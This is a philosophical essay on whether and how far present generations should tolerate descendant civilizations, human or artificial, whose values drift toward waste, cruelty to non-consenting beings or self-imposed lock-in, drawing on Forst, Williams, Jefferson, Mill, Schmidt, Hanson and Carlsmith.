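# The limits of toleration toward descendants who become intolerant or cruel

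## What toleration is and what it would mean to tolerate descendants

Toleration means deliberately leaving alone something one objects to, for a reason that outweighs the objection. European writers worked out much of the theory during the religious conflicts that followed the Reformation, when Catholics and Protestants had to decide whether they could live beside people they thought disastrously wrong. Later philosophers applied the idea to sex, speech and the customs of minorities. Nearly all of this work concerns people who are alive at the same time.

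A similar question arises between generations. A descendant civilization is a society that grows out of the present one, whether its members are human, altered human or artificial. Because societies change what they care about over time, a process known as value drift, such a civilization may come to hold values that people now would find strange or repellent. A liberal may hold that later people have a right to choose their own values, much as people today chose theirs without the consent of people in the twelfth century. It is less clear whether that right covers descendants who torment weaker beings, or who silence their critics and vote away their own freedom. If it doesn't, there is a further question about what people living earlier may do.

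### The parts of toleration

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, the philosopher Rainer Forst builds on work by Preston King from 1976 and divides toleration into three components. The tolerant person must object to the practice as wrong or bad. They must also have a reason to accept it anyway that overrides the objection without removing it. Finally, there must be a point of rejection, where the reasons against the practice become stronger than the reasons for accepting it.

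*Toleration, power and reason* (Forst, 2019) gives an example of how people with the same objection can tolerate different things. One believer thinks another religion is false but puts up with it for the sake of peace, until it leads to blasphemy. A second believer might share the objection but accept the other faith because people have a right to religious liberty, and refuse to tolerate a rite that injures someone's body.

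Forst describes toleration as a normatively dependent concept, meaning that the reasons for objecting, accepting and rejecting have to come from somewhere else. Someone who urges tolerance toward descendants therefore still has to explain why they deserve it and where it should end. Forst argues that an objection based only on one's own religion or idea of the good life cannot justify a ban, and that rejection requires reasons of justice that one could offer to the other side as equals. Glen Newey doubted that justice offers a standpoint above the political struggle. Even if Forst is right, knowing that a practice passes the limit does not settle what anyone may do to oppose it.

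Heyd (1996), in the essay collection *Toleration*, argues that tolerant people shift their attention from the deed to the doer and temporarily set aside the badness of the deed, rather than weighing one set of reasons against another. The objection to the deed still holds, and attention can shift back to it when the deed is very harmful or when the choice is not really the agent's own, as with small children. I think this matters for descendants because it focuses on those who make the choices.

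If acceptance rests on respect for people who choose, it matters who in the later society chose and how freely. Heyd also holds that only people can tolerate or be tolerated. On that view, "our generation tolerates theirs" is shorthand for the attitudes of many individuals toward many others. If a few people decide for the rest of a civilization, its members did not all make the choice, and they do not all deserve the same respect for it.

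Several attitudes, including indifference, produce the same restraint without being toleration. Bernard Williams, in an essay in Heyd's collection, remarks that people who do not much care what others believe have no need of toleration, any more than they need it toward other people's tastes in food. Distance in time makes indifference easy. Someone who does not care about slave markets in the year 9000 because they are so far away is not tolerating them.

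Approval also differs from toleration, because someone who approves has nothing to put up with. John Horton, in the same volume, adds that some objections should not count as grounds for toleration. Racists who restrain themselves, for example, do not show a virtue, because they had no good reason to object and ought to lose the prejudice. Some of the repugnance people now feel toward imagined descendants may be equally unfounded. Heyd observes that few people in nineteenth-century England were indifferent to their neighbours' sexual practices, while most people in England today have no strong feelings about them. A Victorian who resolved to tolerate the present would have been objecting to some things without good reason.

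Relativism also removes the objection, by denying that anyone is in a position to make it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams discusses a version that applies to time in particular, a "relativism of distance" on which moral appraisal does not apply to societies too remote to be a real option for us. He suspects that justice may be an exception, because past ideas of justice still have a claim on modern people and compete with modern ones. His discussion is mostly about the past, and he notes that the future raises different problems because we cause it, whereas the past caused us. People who help to bring a society about have less excuse for treating it as beyond their judgment.

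### Williams's puzzle

Toleration becomes hard to make sense of once we distinguish it from indifference, approval and relativism. People need it only when they find another way of life deeply unacceptable, but then they seem to have every reason to stop that way of life. Williams writes that toleration is "required only for the intolerable", which makes it look both necessary and impossible.

Williams answers that the tolerant person sees no value in the survival of a bad belief but does value the believer's autonomy, the capacity and freedom to form, revise and act on one's own view of how to live. Toleration then involves a conflict between two goods, which is a familiar difficulty and not a contradiction. Williams admits a weakness in this answer, which is that the people being tolerated may not value autonomy themselves. The answer also works only while there is some autonomy to respect,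 so it applies much better to a society whose members freely choose unusual ways of life than to the victims of such a society.

### Endorsing, judging and interfering

Procedural endorsement means accepting an outcome because of how people chose it, whatever one thinks of its content. Substantive endorsement means accepting it because one thinks its content is good. For example, a voter whose party loses an election might think the new government's programme is foolish but accept its right to govern because the count was honest. A neighbour who backed the winners accepts the programme because she likes it. If it later emerges that officials faked the count, the first voter's reason for accepting the government is gone, but the neighbour may still be happy with the programme.

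Nobody knows what values people in the distant future will hold, so procedural endorsement is the only kind anyone could give to all of those values in advance. It is less clear which procedures deserve endorsement. Gradual change through open argument seems acceptable and conquest does not, but a change that ancestors themselves started through schooling is harder to judge. Williams also points out that procedure matters little to believers who are not liberals, because they care about whether their way of life survives.

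Whether a future is bad is a separate question from whether anyone may interfere with it. Williams finds no argument of principle that leads from thinking a practice wrong to thinking the state should suppress it. Interference means preventing, overriding or penalising a choice. Godfrey-Smith, in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, defines toleration as non-interference and treats coercion or constraint as central to interference. Civil argument does not count as interference, and hostile speech and economic incentives are borderline. By this standard, a person can condemn a possible future society in the strongest terms, and write books urging people never to found it, and still be tolerant. A law that no later parliament could repeal would be a constraint, while a bequest payable only to great-grandchildren who keep the family religion would be borderline.

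Someone might also think a particular future is excellent and still deny that anyone may force later people to live in it.

### What time changes

Distant generations relate to each other differently than contemporaries do, which undermines some of the usual reasons for toleration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* begins with the lack of direct reciprocity, since people whose lives do not overlap cannot cooperate or trade. Power is also permanently one-sided, because the living can deplete resources that later people will need, while remote later people cannot affect the lives of the living.

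Hostile groups often leave each other alone because neither can win, and Williams counts on reminders of this, along with the plain evils of intolerance and scepticism about fanatics, to sustain toleration in the modern world. People alive now cannot make a truce with distant descendants, so toleration of them lacks this support. One common reason for limiting toleration is also weaker, since distant descendants cannot threaten their ancestors' safety, though Karl Popper's worry that the intolerant may destroy a tolerant society still applies among the descendants themselves. Descendants could still harm their ancestors if people have interests in what happens after their deaths, as some philosophers think. They might, for example, wreck a project to which someone devoted their life.

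Ancestors also do not know which individuals will exist or exactly what those individuals will want, though they can sometimes predict broad trends. When they object to a descendant's practice, they are therefore usually objecting to something they have only predicted.

The largest difference is that ancestors cannot avoid influencing their descendants. They shape later people's desires and circumstances and affect who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on generations cites a European Commission finding that Erasmus, a student exchange programme with more than 15 million participants since 1987, may have led to over a million births, mostly of people who very likely would not otherwise exist. If an exchange programme can do that, a serious attempt to steer descendants' values over several centuries would also change who those descendants are.

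As a result, the people whose cruel choices the ancestors hoped to prevent might never be born, and it is then unclear whose choice the ancestors overrode. But whoever does exist will have interests, so it doesn't follow that ancestors may do as they please. On what the encyclopedia entry calls a weak person-affecting view, an action can wrong those people even if it leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise have been. On that view, a generation born under an oppressive and unalterable constitution could complain of it, even if its members owe their existence to the history that produced it.

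Ancestors cannot avoid influencing their descendants, but they can still tolerate them in a narrower sense, by declining to close off or penalise their choices. Heyd notes that people show tolerance mainly to independent others and try to mould the character of their own children. Descendants resemble both groups, so even this narrower toleration does not fit easily with ordinary habits.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who will have no power later can be said to tolerate at all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tolerant agent must have the power to negate what she tolerates and hold back from using it. Cohen, in *Defining Toleration*, requires only that the agent believe she has the power to interfere. Forst disagreed with Newey on this point, and offered Ayatollah Khomeini before the Iranian revolution as an example of a man who was intolerant without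 being in power. If intolerance needs no power, a powerless minority can also be tolerant, provided it would not suppress others given the chance. Horton also allows for this kind of tolerant disposition.

Forst's view is the better account of attitudes. A person can sincerely hope that descendants will be left free to make choices the person deplores, and that hope reveals something about the person even if it has no effect. But the dispute matters less between generations than it first appears to, because ancestors do have power early on. They can write constitutions, found institutions and leave instructions to people who will outlive them. An ancestor who foresees an objectionable choice and declines to block it in advance meets even the stricter definitions of toleration. If nothing an ancestor does now could affect the later choice, the ancestor can have only a tolerant disposition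 toward it.

### Three test cases

Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* is about how to treat agents with different values, including AI systems. In it, he imagines law-abiding, cooperative people who harm no one and mainly want to spend their own resources making paperclips. In a later version, they become the dominant group by entirely fair means, and most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith calls this a "catastrophic waste of potential" but denies that it warrants the force one may use against aggressors.

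In the cruelty case, a descendant civilization's citizens flourish and govern themselves freely while keeping other sentient beings in severe pain. Those beings are moral patients, meaning their welfare matters for its own sake, and they had no say in the arrangement.

In the closure case, a free and informed society outlaws dissent and then votes to give all power to guardians whom no later generation can remove. This results in lock-in, where institutions or values persist for a very long time because later people cannot change them.

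## The case for leaving descendants to choose their own values

The society in the paperclip case is the easiest of the three to tolerate because its people hurt nobody. Someone could give four arguments for leaving them alone: the dead have no authority over the living, the freedom of future people matters as much as anyone's, present values may not be good enough to hand down unchanged, and descendants were never going to share all our values anyway. These arguments do not all justify the same amount of restraint.

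### The earth belongs to the living

Thomas Jefferson believed that nobody in Europe or America had ever asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, argued that it has no such right, in roughly these steps:

1. The earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, which means that they may use it and take its produce during their lives. The dead have no rights over it.
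2. A landowner therefore has no natural right to make the next occupant pay his debts. If he had one, he could spend several generations' income in advance, and the land would really belong to the dead.
3. A society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, so a whole generation cannot do this either.
4. No authority stands above two successive generations, which relate to each other like two independent nations.
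5. Laws and constitutions get their force from the will of the people who made them, so no society can make a perpetual one.

Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and held that every law and constitution naturally expires after that time. He thought a power of repeal was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law alive after most people have stopped wanting it. In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, he wrote that each new majority may change its laws and institutions as it likes, and that only the "inherent and unalienable rights of man" are unchangeable.

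Jefferson was thinking mainly about debts and laws, but his argument extends easily to values. If a generation cannot oblige its successors to repay its debts, it can hardly oblige them to keep its religion.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in 1790 that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. If they benefit from improvements the dead made, they are obliged to carry out the wishes that came with those improvements. Some debts also benefit people not yet born, such as money borrowed to repel an invasion. Madison feared that laws with a fixed expiry date would create factions and make property rights uncertain. He also thought that silence had to count as consent to inherited laws, because otherwise majority decisions would not bind anyone who came of age later.

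These objections are strong against automatic expiry but weaker against the idea that descendants may choose their own values. People who use their grandparents' railway may well owe money to the bondholders, but it is harder to see how they could owe their grandparents agreement about God. Madison's remark about the wishes of the dead comes closest to supporting such a debt, since a founder might leave a town a hospital on condition that it treats the poor. But growing up in a civilization hardly counts as accepting its terms, because nobody can turn it down the way a town can turn down a hospital.

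In *Sovereignty across living generations* (2025), the philosopher Axel Gosseries defends a similar position without the nineteen-year limit. He argues that inherited constitutions have no democratic authority over the living, for two reasons. First, people's latest decision normally replaces their earlier ones, as when a patient rewrites instructions about her future medical care. Second, people should have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects them, so the dead should have none if nothing that happens now can affect them. People who believe some interests survive death will not fully accept this, though even they would presumably give the dead only a small say.

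Gosseries's opponent, Alessandro Ferrara, thinks a constitution's author is the whole people across all its generations. Ferrara imagines six successive generations that each overhaul the political system, for example by replacing a presidency with a parliamentary government or by abolishing one of two legislative chambers. Gosseries has to say that none of them acts illegitimately, and Ferrara objects that such a country no longer has a constitution in any real sense. Gosseries agrees that constant upheaval could be expensive and could even destroy a country's identity, but he denies that this makes it illegitimate. He seems to be right. A society that overturned its values every thirty years might be a miserable place, but its residents would be the ones with grounds for complaint.

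Earlier generations have limited control over later law. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, imagines a present-day Armenian law that requires special commemorations of the Armenian genocide in 2115 and 2215. If Armenians repeal it in 2114, the people who passed it can do nothing. Earlier generations have more power over later circumstances. Destroying an island, for example, keeps visitors away more surely than a law against landing there. *Constitutions and Future Generations* points out that rigid constitutional guarantees may protect later generations from their predecessors but may also threaten the sovereignty of those later generations.

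Jefferson's premise is that the living are masters of their own persons. This gives them no right to rule anyone else, so the sovereignty argument fits the paperclip case much better than the cruelty case.

### The freedom of future people

In *The freedom of future people* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt defends what he calls long-term liberalism. On this view, freedom should be a central goal of institutions, policy and social norms, and people should often pay particular attention to how their actions will affect freedom in the distant future.

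Schmidt measures freedom by the options open to a person, and he counts someone as free to do something only if they are able to do it. Options are valuable even before people know which ones they will want, much as money is useful to someone who has not decided what to buy. People's tastes change, and they need to try things before committing. They also learn from other people's experiments in living, and without choices they tend to lose their sense of control over their lives. These reasons held in the past and hold today, and unless something relevant changes, they will still hold in the year 3000. Anyone who values present freedom for these reasons should therefore value future freedom too.

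Some of the reasons get stronger over longer periods. A social experiment that demands sacrifices has more time to produce benefits, and more people can learn from it. If societies keep changing as quickly as they have over the past two centuries, later people will probably want to live very differently from us, so leaving them the means to do so becomes more important.

The phrase "unless something relevant changes" is important here because descendants might have minds that never grow bored, never regret a commitment and gain nothing from variety. Descendants who wanted only to make paperclips for their entire lives would have little use for a wide choice of careers. Schmidt's reasons would apply to them only weakly, although they would still have an interest in making paperclips without interference.

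Schmidt also distinguishes two ways freedom might matter. If freedom has telic value, having more of it is good, and we should promote it. If it has deontic value, we should respect people as agents who set their own ends. That means not interfering with them even when interference would make them better off or give them more options.

To rank futures by telic value, Schmidt adds up everyone's freedom but gives more weight to gains for people who have little. A person with overall freedom *f* contributes *w*(*f*), where *w* rises more slowly as *f* grows. If *w* were the square root, for example, raising someone from 0 to 4 units would add 2 to the total, while raising someone from 100 to 104 would add only about 0.2. For deontic value, Schmidt instead assumes that everyone should have enough freedom, and that nobody should severely violate or unjustifiably reduce anyone's freedom.

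Promoting freedom (its telic value) and respecting it (its deontic value) can require opposite actions. Suppose people today foresee that a later society will freely adopt a strict monastic rule that leaves its members with few options. Someone who only wants to promote freedom has a reason to prevent this, while someone who respects freedom has a reason to allow it, at least if every member agrees and can leave. Toleration therefore rests mostly on deontic value. Schmidt suspects, however, that telic value, properly spelled out, captures whatever is plausible about deontic value. If he is right, long-term liberalism supports leaving descendants alone only when this makes people freer overall.

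The number of future people makes this problem worse. Schmidt cites estimates that start at 10<sup>14</sup> and go far higher. If their freedom adds up, a small gain for all of them could outweigh a great deal of coercion of one generation. Schmidt discusses this worry as it applies to people alive today and replies that freedom at one time usually makes later freedom more likely, because institutions persist and reinforce themselves. Dictatorships that promised freedom after a few years of repression have a poor record. This is good evidence against sacrificing one generation's liberty for its successors, but it describes a tendency and does not give any generation a right against interference.

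### Present values are probably wrong somewhere

Most societies once held that slaves and women were morally inferior to property-owning men, and many accepted torture and cruelty to animals. Those who held these views were mostly as sincere as people are today. *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress* cites psychological research on bias, motivated reasoning and the persistence of false beliefs, which gives people today little reason to think they are immune to similar errors. If some present values are wrong and nobody can reliably say which, forcing all of them on descendants would preserve the mistakes.

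In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher accepts that current morality may not be correct, and suggests that people might try to find out where moral progress lies and get there early. But he adds that anyone who is convinced current morality is right also has a reason to study how it might change, to protect against the changes. A prediction that values will shift does not by itself show which response is sensible.

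In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022), Danaher and Jeroen Hopster distinguish eight possible responses to the prospect of moral revolutions, but do not try to show that any of them is right. The responses vary with how certain people are about the change, whether they are asking what to do or what to believe, and their ethical and metaethical assumptions.

Someone who is sure that descendants will rightly condemn meat-eating can stop eating meat now. If they know only that some current practice will look monstrous, they can't tell which one to give up, but they still have a reason to avoid making current practices permanent. Someone else might hold their moral beliefs less firmly without changing how they live.

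Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, also affects this argument. Rini (2015) remarks that when people think about the moral future, it no longer seems remote from ordinary life to ask whether there are objective moral facts and whether we can know them. If there are such facts and later people are better at finding them, their disagreement with us is evidence that we are wrong. If there are none, descendants who reject our values have not discovered a moral truth. Humility is then a somewhat weaker reason to let them choose, but ancestors also can't justify imposing their own values by claiming that those values are true.

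The most serious difficulty is that values can change without improving. *Predicting Future Morality*, an online post, discusses the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that changing circumstances explain recent moral change better than progress in moral reasoning does, and gives the example of the sexual revolution that followed the contraceptive pill. If circumstances drive moral change, a future society might bring back slavery because it had become profitable, and that society's approval would be no evidence about whether slavery is wrong.

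The argument from humility can survive this objection if it assumes only that somebody should be able to correct mistakes, not that descendants will know better. Schmidt argues on similar grounds that we should avoid choices later people cannot reverse, because they will understand their own circumstances better than we can and may know more in general. This reasoning supports leaving descendants room to change their minds. It gives less support to any particular decision they make, and none to one that prevents later correction.

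People are also less sure about some moral questions than others. A person can seriously doubt the value of privacy or national loyalty but have almost no doubt that torture is wrong. Schmidt acknowledges that uncertainty sometimes favours restriction, because the moral risk of allowing factory farming might far outweigh any reasons for it.

### Descendants were always going to differ

Hanson argues for letting descendants go their own way, addressing people who want artificial intelligence to keep human values forever. He claims that human beings are very culturally plastic, and that over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly followed technological and economic change. He expects those rates to probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. These claims imply that even our biological descendants will soon have very different values,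 perhaps soon enough that some people alive now will have to live alongside them.

In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson extends the point to machines. He counts culture as part of what people pass on, so he regards AI systems that inherit human habits such as friendship, law and curiosity as descendants. He compares fear of them to a proposal that nobody should ever leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed. Before anyone has left, Hanson says, the future space people are some of our descendants, so it makes no sense to treat them as a rival tribe.

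Hanson's claims about culture are mostly plausible, although the fiftyfold figure depends on a contested forecast of economic growth. His argument is weaker when it moves from what will happen to what people should accept. He says natural selection does not favour people who put their own generation ahead of later ones, but it has favoured plenty of things that nobody should endorse. People also knew there would be more wars after 1918, and this did not make it wrong to try to prevent them.

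Hanson's argument works better as a demand for consistency. Most people do not think they are entitled to control what their great-great-grandchildren believe, even though they know those beliefs will probably shock them. Someone who accepts this, but would go to great lengths to stop some other kind of descendant from having strange values, has to explain the difference. A good answer might be that the other descendants would kill people, or would care about nothing that anyone has ever cared about. A critic could also be consistent by trying to slow cultural change among humans as well. Hanson thinks that would have been a disaster in the past, because most people would have voted against most changes if they had seen them coming.

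### Boundaries and meddling in the paperclip case

Carlsmith separates two fears that people often treat as one when they imagine powerful agents with alien values. One is that these agents will kill people, take their property or overthrow the government. The other is that they will gain influence fairly and then spend most of the world's resources on something worthless. In the paperclip case, the first fear is entirely absent, so we can ask how much the second can justify by itself.

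Carlsmith describes liberal societies as dividing the world into spaces that belong to different people, such as their bodies, homes and possessions. Many liberal norms protect the boundaries between these spaces by forbidding theft and requiring consent. A "meddling preference" is about what someone else does inside a space that is properly theirs, such as wanting the neighbours to give up stamp collecting, Mormonism or making paperclips. Wanting them to stop stealing bicycles is not a meddling preference, because theft crosses a boundary.

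Liberals do not normally think that meddling preferences justify force. The paperclip enthusiasts' rise to dominance does not change this, because they achieve it without violating anyone's rights, trading only with informed and willing partners and persuading people openly. If nobody had a right to stop them from filling the first warehouse with paperclips, it is hard to say when someone would gain that right, even by the millionth.

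Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to a traveller who wakes up in a peaceful civilization of paperclip makers with no suffering and very little happiness. He thinks the traveller should mostly leave the inhabitants alone, and perhaps move to another planet, even if the traveller had the power to take over and put the factories to better use.

He still regards a future of paperclips as a catastrophic waste, so he allows people to compete for the future by fair means. No one owns distant galaxies yet, and he compares a contest over them to a race between two countries to settle uninhabited land. A country may try hard to win, but the other country is not invading it by taking part.

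Someone who judges actions only by their results will find this restraint baffling. If the galaxies could have supported trillions of happy lives, the loss is greater than that of any war in history, and a little coercion early on seems justified to prevent it. Carlsmith replies that the more differences in values people treat as grounds for coercion, the more they invite either constant violence or a world in which everyone has the same values. The paperclip makers could use the same reasoning to justify seizing everyone else's resources. This reply is persuasive in a world of many groups that each think the others are wasting the universe. It would not persuade someone who was certain of being right and of winning, which is one reason humility matters to the liberal case.

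The comparison with hobbies also becomes somewhat weaker at large scale. Stamp collecting is easy to tolerate partly because it leaves plenty of room for everything else. Carlsmith partly answers this worry by stipulating that everyone else keeps a territory enormous by present standards. He also admits that liberalism is not neutral about which boundaries count.

Applying this to later generations requires one more assumption. Boundaries between neighbours are fairly clear, but no one has yet settled who has a say over the year 3000. An ancestor's wishes about that year count as meddling only if it belongs to the people who will live in it, which is Jefferson's first premise again.

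### Three reasons for holding on

Martin Golding, in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972), argued that we have obligations to members of our moral community. For remote generations, membership depends on whether we can recognise what is good for them as good by our own social ideal. The further away they are, the less likely their ideals are to resemble ours, and the more doubtful our obligations become. Meijers (2018), in *Justice Between Generations*, observes that theories which base justice on shared institutions, a common culture or cooperation for mutual advantage also cannot easily include future people.

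If Golding is right, people today may owe very little to paperclip enthusiasts in the distant future. They would not have to save resources for them, for instance. But having no duty to help people does not give anyone permission to control them. Golding himself suggested that if we have any obligation to distant generations, it may be an obligation not to plan for them. His view also seems too narrow. Someone who falls ill in a thousand years from carelessly buried poison has a complaint against whoever buried it, even if their ideals differ.

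Samuel Scheffler's objection, in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), is that people who value things normally want them to last. He defends a kind of conservatism, the view that we have special reasons to preserve valuable things that already exist. If a musical tradition dies out and an equally good one replaces it, people who loved the first have still lost something. Schmidt draws on Scheffler's earlier thought experiment in which humanity becomes unable to have children. Many present activities, including research and building institutions, would then lose much of their point. People therefore depend on their successors to give meaning to what they do now, and they have a stake in what those successors care about.

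This explains why value drift can hurt even when it wrongs nobody. It is less clear how much continuity this calls for. Danaher notes that the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in her comments on Scheffler, suggests that people also want the general practice of valuing things to continue. Descendants with unfamiliar passions could satisfy that wish. A reason to preserve a tradition is mainly a reason to look after it and teach it well. Parents who love chess have good reason to teach their children to play, but that does not entitle them to stop their grown children from giving it up.

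In *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, an essay in the same 1996 collection as Heyd's, T. M. Scanlon points out that tolerant people give up more than the power to punish. They also allow everyone an equal part in the informal process that shapes a society's customs, so their children may grow up in a culture that the parents would have hated but had no right to prevent. Scanlon thinks this risk is worth accepting because intolerance damages people's relations with their fellow citizens by treating some of them as less than full members of society.

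Toleration is a greater sacrifice between generations than between fellow citizens. A tolerant citizen can at least keep arguing for their customs, whereas a tolerant ancestor eventually has to stop and may lose every custom they cared about. Ancestors also benefit less, since they will never live among the people they tolerate. But descendants have to live with each other, and if an earlier generation could establish its own customs as the only proper ones, later people who departed from them would be second-class members of their own society. Scanlon's reason for toleration therefore still applies, although most of the benefit goes to descendants rather than to the ancestors who tolerate them.

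### The strength of the presumption

Together, the four arguments support a presumption that descendants should be left to choose their own values. Anyone who wants to block or penalise their choices needs a better reason than finding their values ugly, strange or wasteful. Critics may still argue against those values, teach different ones and compete fairly for influence.

The presumption is strong for choices like those in the paperclip case. It can hold even if Carlsmith is right that the result would be a catastrophe, as long as the size of a loss does not by itself justify coercion. Someone who thinks it does will treat the presumption as a useful rule of thumb to drop when the stakes are high enough.

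The presumption weakens in other cases because the reasons behind it no longer support it. Someone's authority over their own life is no reason to let them hurt a being who never agreed to it. Moral humility gives little reason to tolerate a practice that almost every serious moral view condemns. The value of future freedom and the need to correct mistakes both count against letting one generation take choices away from later ones. Hanson's appeal to consistency doesn't support toleration in such cases either, since people do not tolerate torture or tyranny from their own grandchildren.

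## Harm to beings who had no part in the choice

Like the paperclip makers, the citizens in the cruelty case can appeal to their freedom, but the beings they keep in pain had no part in the choice. Liberals since John Stuart Mill have had a reason to think that this takes away the citizens' claim to be left alone.

### Mill's principle and the argument built on it

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. Other people may argue with him or beg him to stop, but they may not punish him for living foolishly. Mill protects conduct that affects only the person himself, or that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". He counts only direct effects, since almost anything a person does may eventually affect somebody else.

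Mill's remarks on the family come closer to the cruelty case. Husbands in his day had almost despotic power over their wives, and people resented any law that came between a father and his children. Mill thought these people were confusing liberty with power. He held that a man should be free in his own concerns, but not when he acts for someone else "under the pretext that the affairs of the other are his own affairs".

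The same thought gives an argument about whole societies:

1. Self-determination is a claim to govern one's own affairs.
2. If a group makes another being suffer severely without its consent, what happens to that being is not only the group's own affair.
3. Respect for self-determination therefore does not protect the practice.

On this argument, the citizens in the cruelty case may choose their own religion, marriage customs and taxes. But when they keep other beings in pain, they are exercising power over someone else, even if they vote on it among themselves. Similarly, keeping a stranger locked in a cellar would not be a private matter for the households on a street, even if they all agreed to it.

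The word "severely" is needed because nearly every collective decision affects someone who did not agree to it. A new railway spoils a view, and a plough kills mice. If every such effect cancelled a group's claim to decide, no group would have any self-determination.

The argument removes only one reason for restraint. Mill himself thought that harm to others creates a case for punishment, but he also thought that trying to control people sometimes causes greater evils than it prevents.

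### Who belongs to the self-governing group

A defender of the practice might reply that societies often impose burdens on members who object. A pacifist has to pay for the army, for example, and nobody concludes that her country lacks self-government. Perhaps the beings in pain are likewise members of the civilization who are on the losing side.

Mill distrusted this use of the word "self-government". He pointed out that the people who hold power are often not the people they hold it over, and that under so-called self-government each person is really governed by all the rest. A majority may want to oppress a minority, so society needs protection against majorities as much as against kings.

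The pacifist can vote and campaign, and the army defends her too. The beings in the cruelty case can't vote or campaign, and they get nothing in return. If they are members of the society, it governs them without regard for their most basic interests, and the other members' freedom does not excuse this. If they are not members, the citizens are ruling outsiders, much as an empire rules a colony, and an empire's right to govern itself never included a right to govern the colony. The society's right to govern itself therefore does not protect the practice in either case.

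Some victims could never vote, but that does not make it acceptable to hurt them, just as parents may not hurt a baby because it cannot vote. Carlsmith defends strong boundaries around people's homes and property, but he denies that those boundaries allow anyone to torture a child "even in your own living room with the blinds drawn". He says the same about digital minds, which people may one day be able to run, and hurt, on a personal computer.

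Carlsmith observes that when people think it right to cross a boundary, it is often because someone inside it is violating another boundary. His examples are child abuse, genocide and Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, in which humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children. So objecting to a neighbour's torture chamber, unlike objecting to a stamp collection, is not meddling.

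### When descendants deny that anyone is suffering

The citizens might sincerely believe that their victims do not matter. The cruelty case stipulates that the victims are sentient and in severe pain, so citizens who think the victims feel nothing are mistaken. Real ancestors and descendants would have no stipulation to tell them whether the victims can suffer.

The descendants might sincerely believe that the creatures they use are unconscious. If they are wrong, their sincerity affects how much we should blame them, but the creatures still suffer. Similarly, a hunter who shoots someone in a hedge he honestly believed was empty may be innocent of murder, but the person is still injured, and the shot was not the hunter's private business. A right to self-determination also can't include the authority to decide who counts morally. If it did, any group could treat any harm as its own affair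 by declaring that its victims felt nothing.

Sincere denial is weak evidence when the people making it benefit from the practice. Mill observed that where one class dominates, much of a country's morality comes from that class's interests and its sense of superiority. His examples include Spartans and their helots, planters and their slaves, and men and women.

A harder case arises if the descendants use a different concept of consciousness. Carlsmith imagines aliens who examine humans and conclude that we lack the kind of mind that matters, because our introspection has the wrong functional structure. If the aliens can be wrong about us even when they apply their concept consistently, we can be wrong about our descendants' creatures by trusting ours. Carlsmith doubts that current ideas of consciousness will hold up under scrutiny well enough to justify the moral importance people give them.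 He worries that they may turn out like phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly thought burning things released. He recommends erring on the side of including more beings.

Descendants may also know more than their ancestors. If a future science of the mind shows that a shrieking machine feels nothing, an ancestor who pities it is wrong. It would matter whether the descendants reached their view through open inquiry or adopted it because it was convenient and stopped investigating.

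Caution has limits too, since nobody can avoid every action that might conceivably hurt something. But even an uncertain harm to others can defeat the claim that a practice is the citizens' own affair. A practice might give a million people a small convenience and have a one in ten chance of keeping a million beings in agony. Hardly anyone would accept a one in ten chance of agony in return for a small convenience, and it is worse to impose that risk on others who get nothing from it. When the chance is one in a billion, it is much less clear what caution requires.

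Finally, the descendants might agree that the creatures are in pain but deny that pain in such creatures matters. Then there is no factual disagreement left to investigate, and anyone who uses the argument has to take a moral position that the descendants reject.

### Victims who exist only because of the practice

Suppose a breeder mates two dogs knowing that their puppy will struggle to breathe all its life. She could have bred a different pair and got a healthy puppy, but it would have been a different puppy. If the dog's life is still worth living, she has not made it worse off, because it would otherwise never have existed. Many people feel that she did something wrong, yet it is hard to say whom she harmed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit wrote the best-known discussion of it.

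Descendants might defend a harmful practice by saying that they created the beings it harms for that purpose, that these beings would never have lived without it, and that the beings therefore have nothing to complain about.

This defence fails if the lives are not worth living, which seems likely for beings in constant severe pain. Their creators then gave them no benefit that could make up for the suffering. Mill thought that giving life to a being who will not have at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence is "a crime against that ...".

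Even if the lives are worth living, we can separate the decision to create the beings from how their creators treat them afterwards. A breeder who kicks her dog makes it worse off than if she had not kicked it, even though she arranged its birth. Parents who had a child only to sell it would also wrong the child by going through with the sale. The descendants' defence therefore doesn't explain why anyone has to go on hurting the beings, even if it explains why they exist.

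The problem is hardest when nobody can remove the pain. Descendants might design creatures whose bodies always hurt and whose lives are, on balance, barely worth living. Nobody could treat these creatures better, and the only alternative was not to make them. On the weak person-affecting view described earlier, they can still complain that their makers wronged them. Someone who rejects that view may have to say that the practice is bad without being bad for anyone. The argument from non-consenting victims is then much weaker, because it requires a victim. The creatures' lack of consent to being created doesn't restore the argument, since even people with wonderful lives didn't consent to being created.

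### Adults who agree to suffer

Suppose the adult members of some future religion choose to spend ten years in pain. If they are well informed and can leave, the argument does not apply to them. Outsiders may find the custom horrible and plead with them to give it up, but under Mill's principle they may not force them to. Parents could not enrol their children, however, because the children would be the ones in pain. Mill complained that people talk as if children were literally part of their father.

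Consent also has to last as long as the suffering does. If a novice joins at twenty and begs to be let out at twenty-five, she is no longer choosing to suffer, and the people who keep her there are imposing the pain on her.

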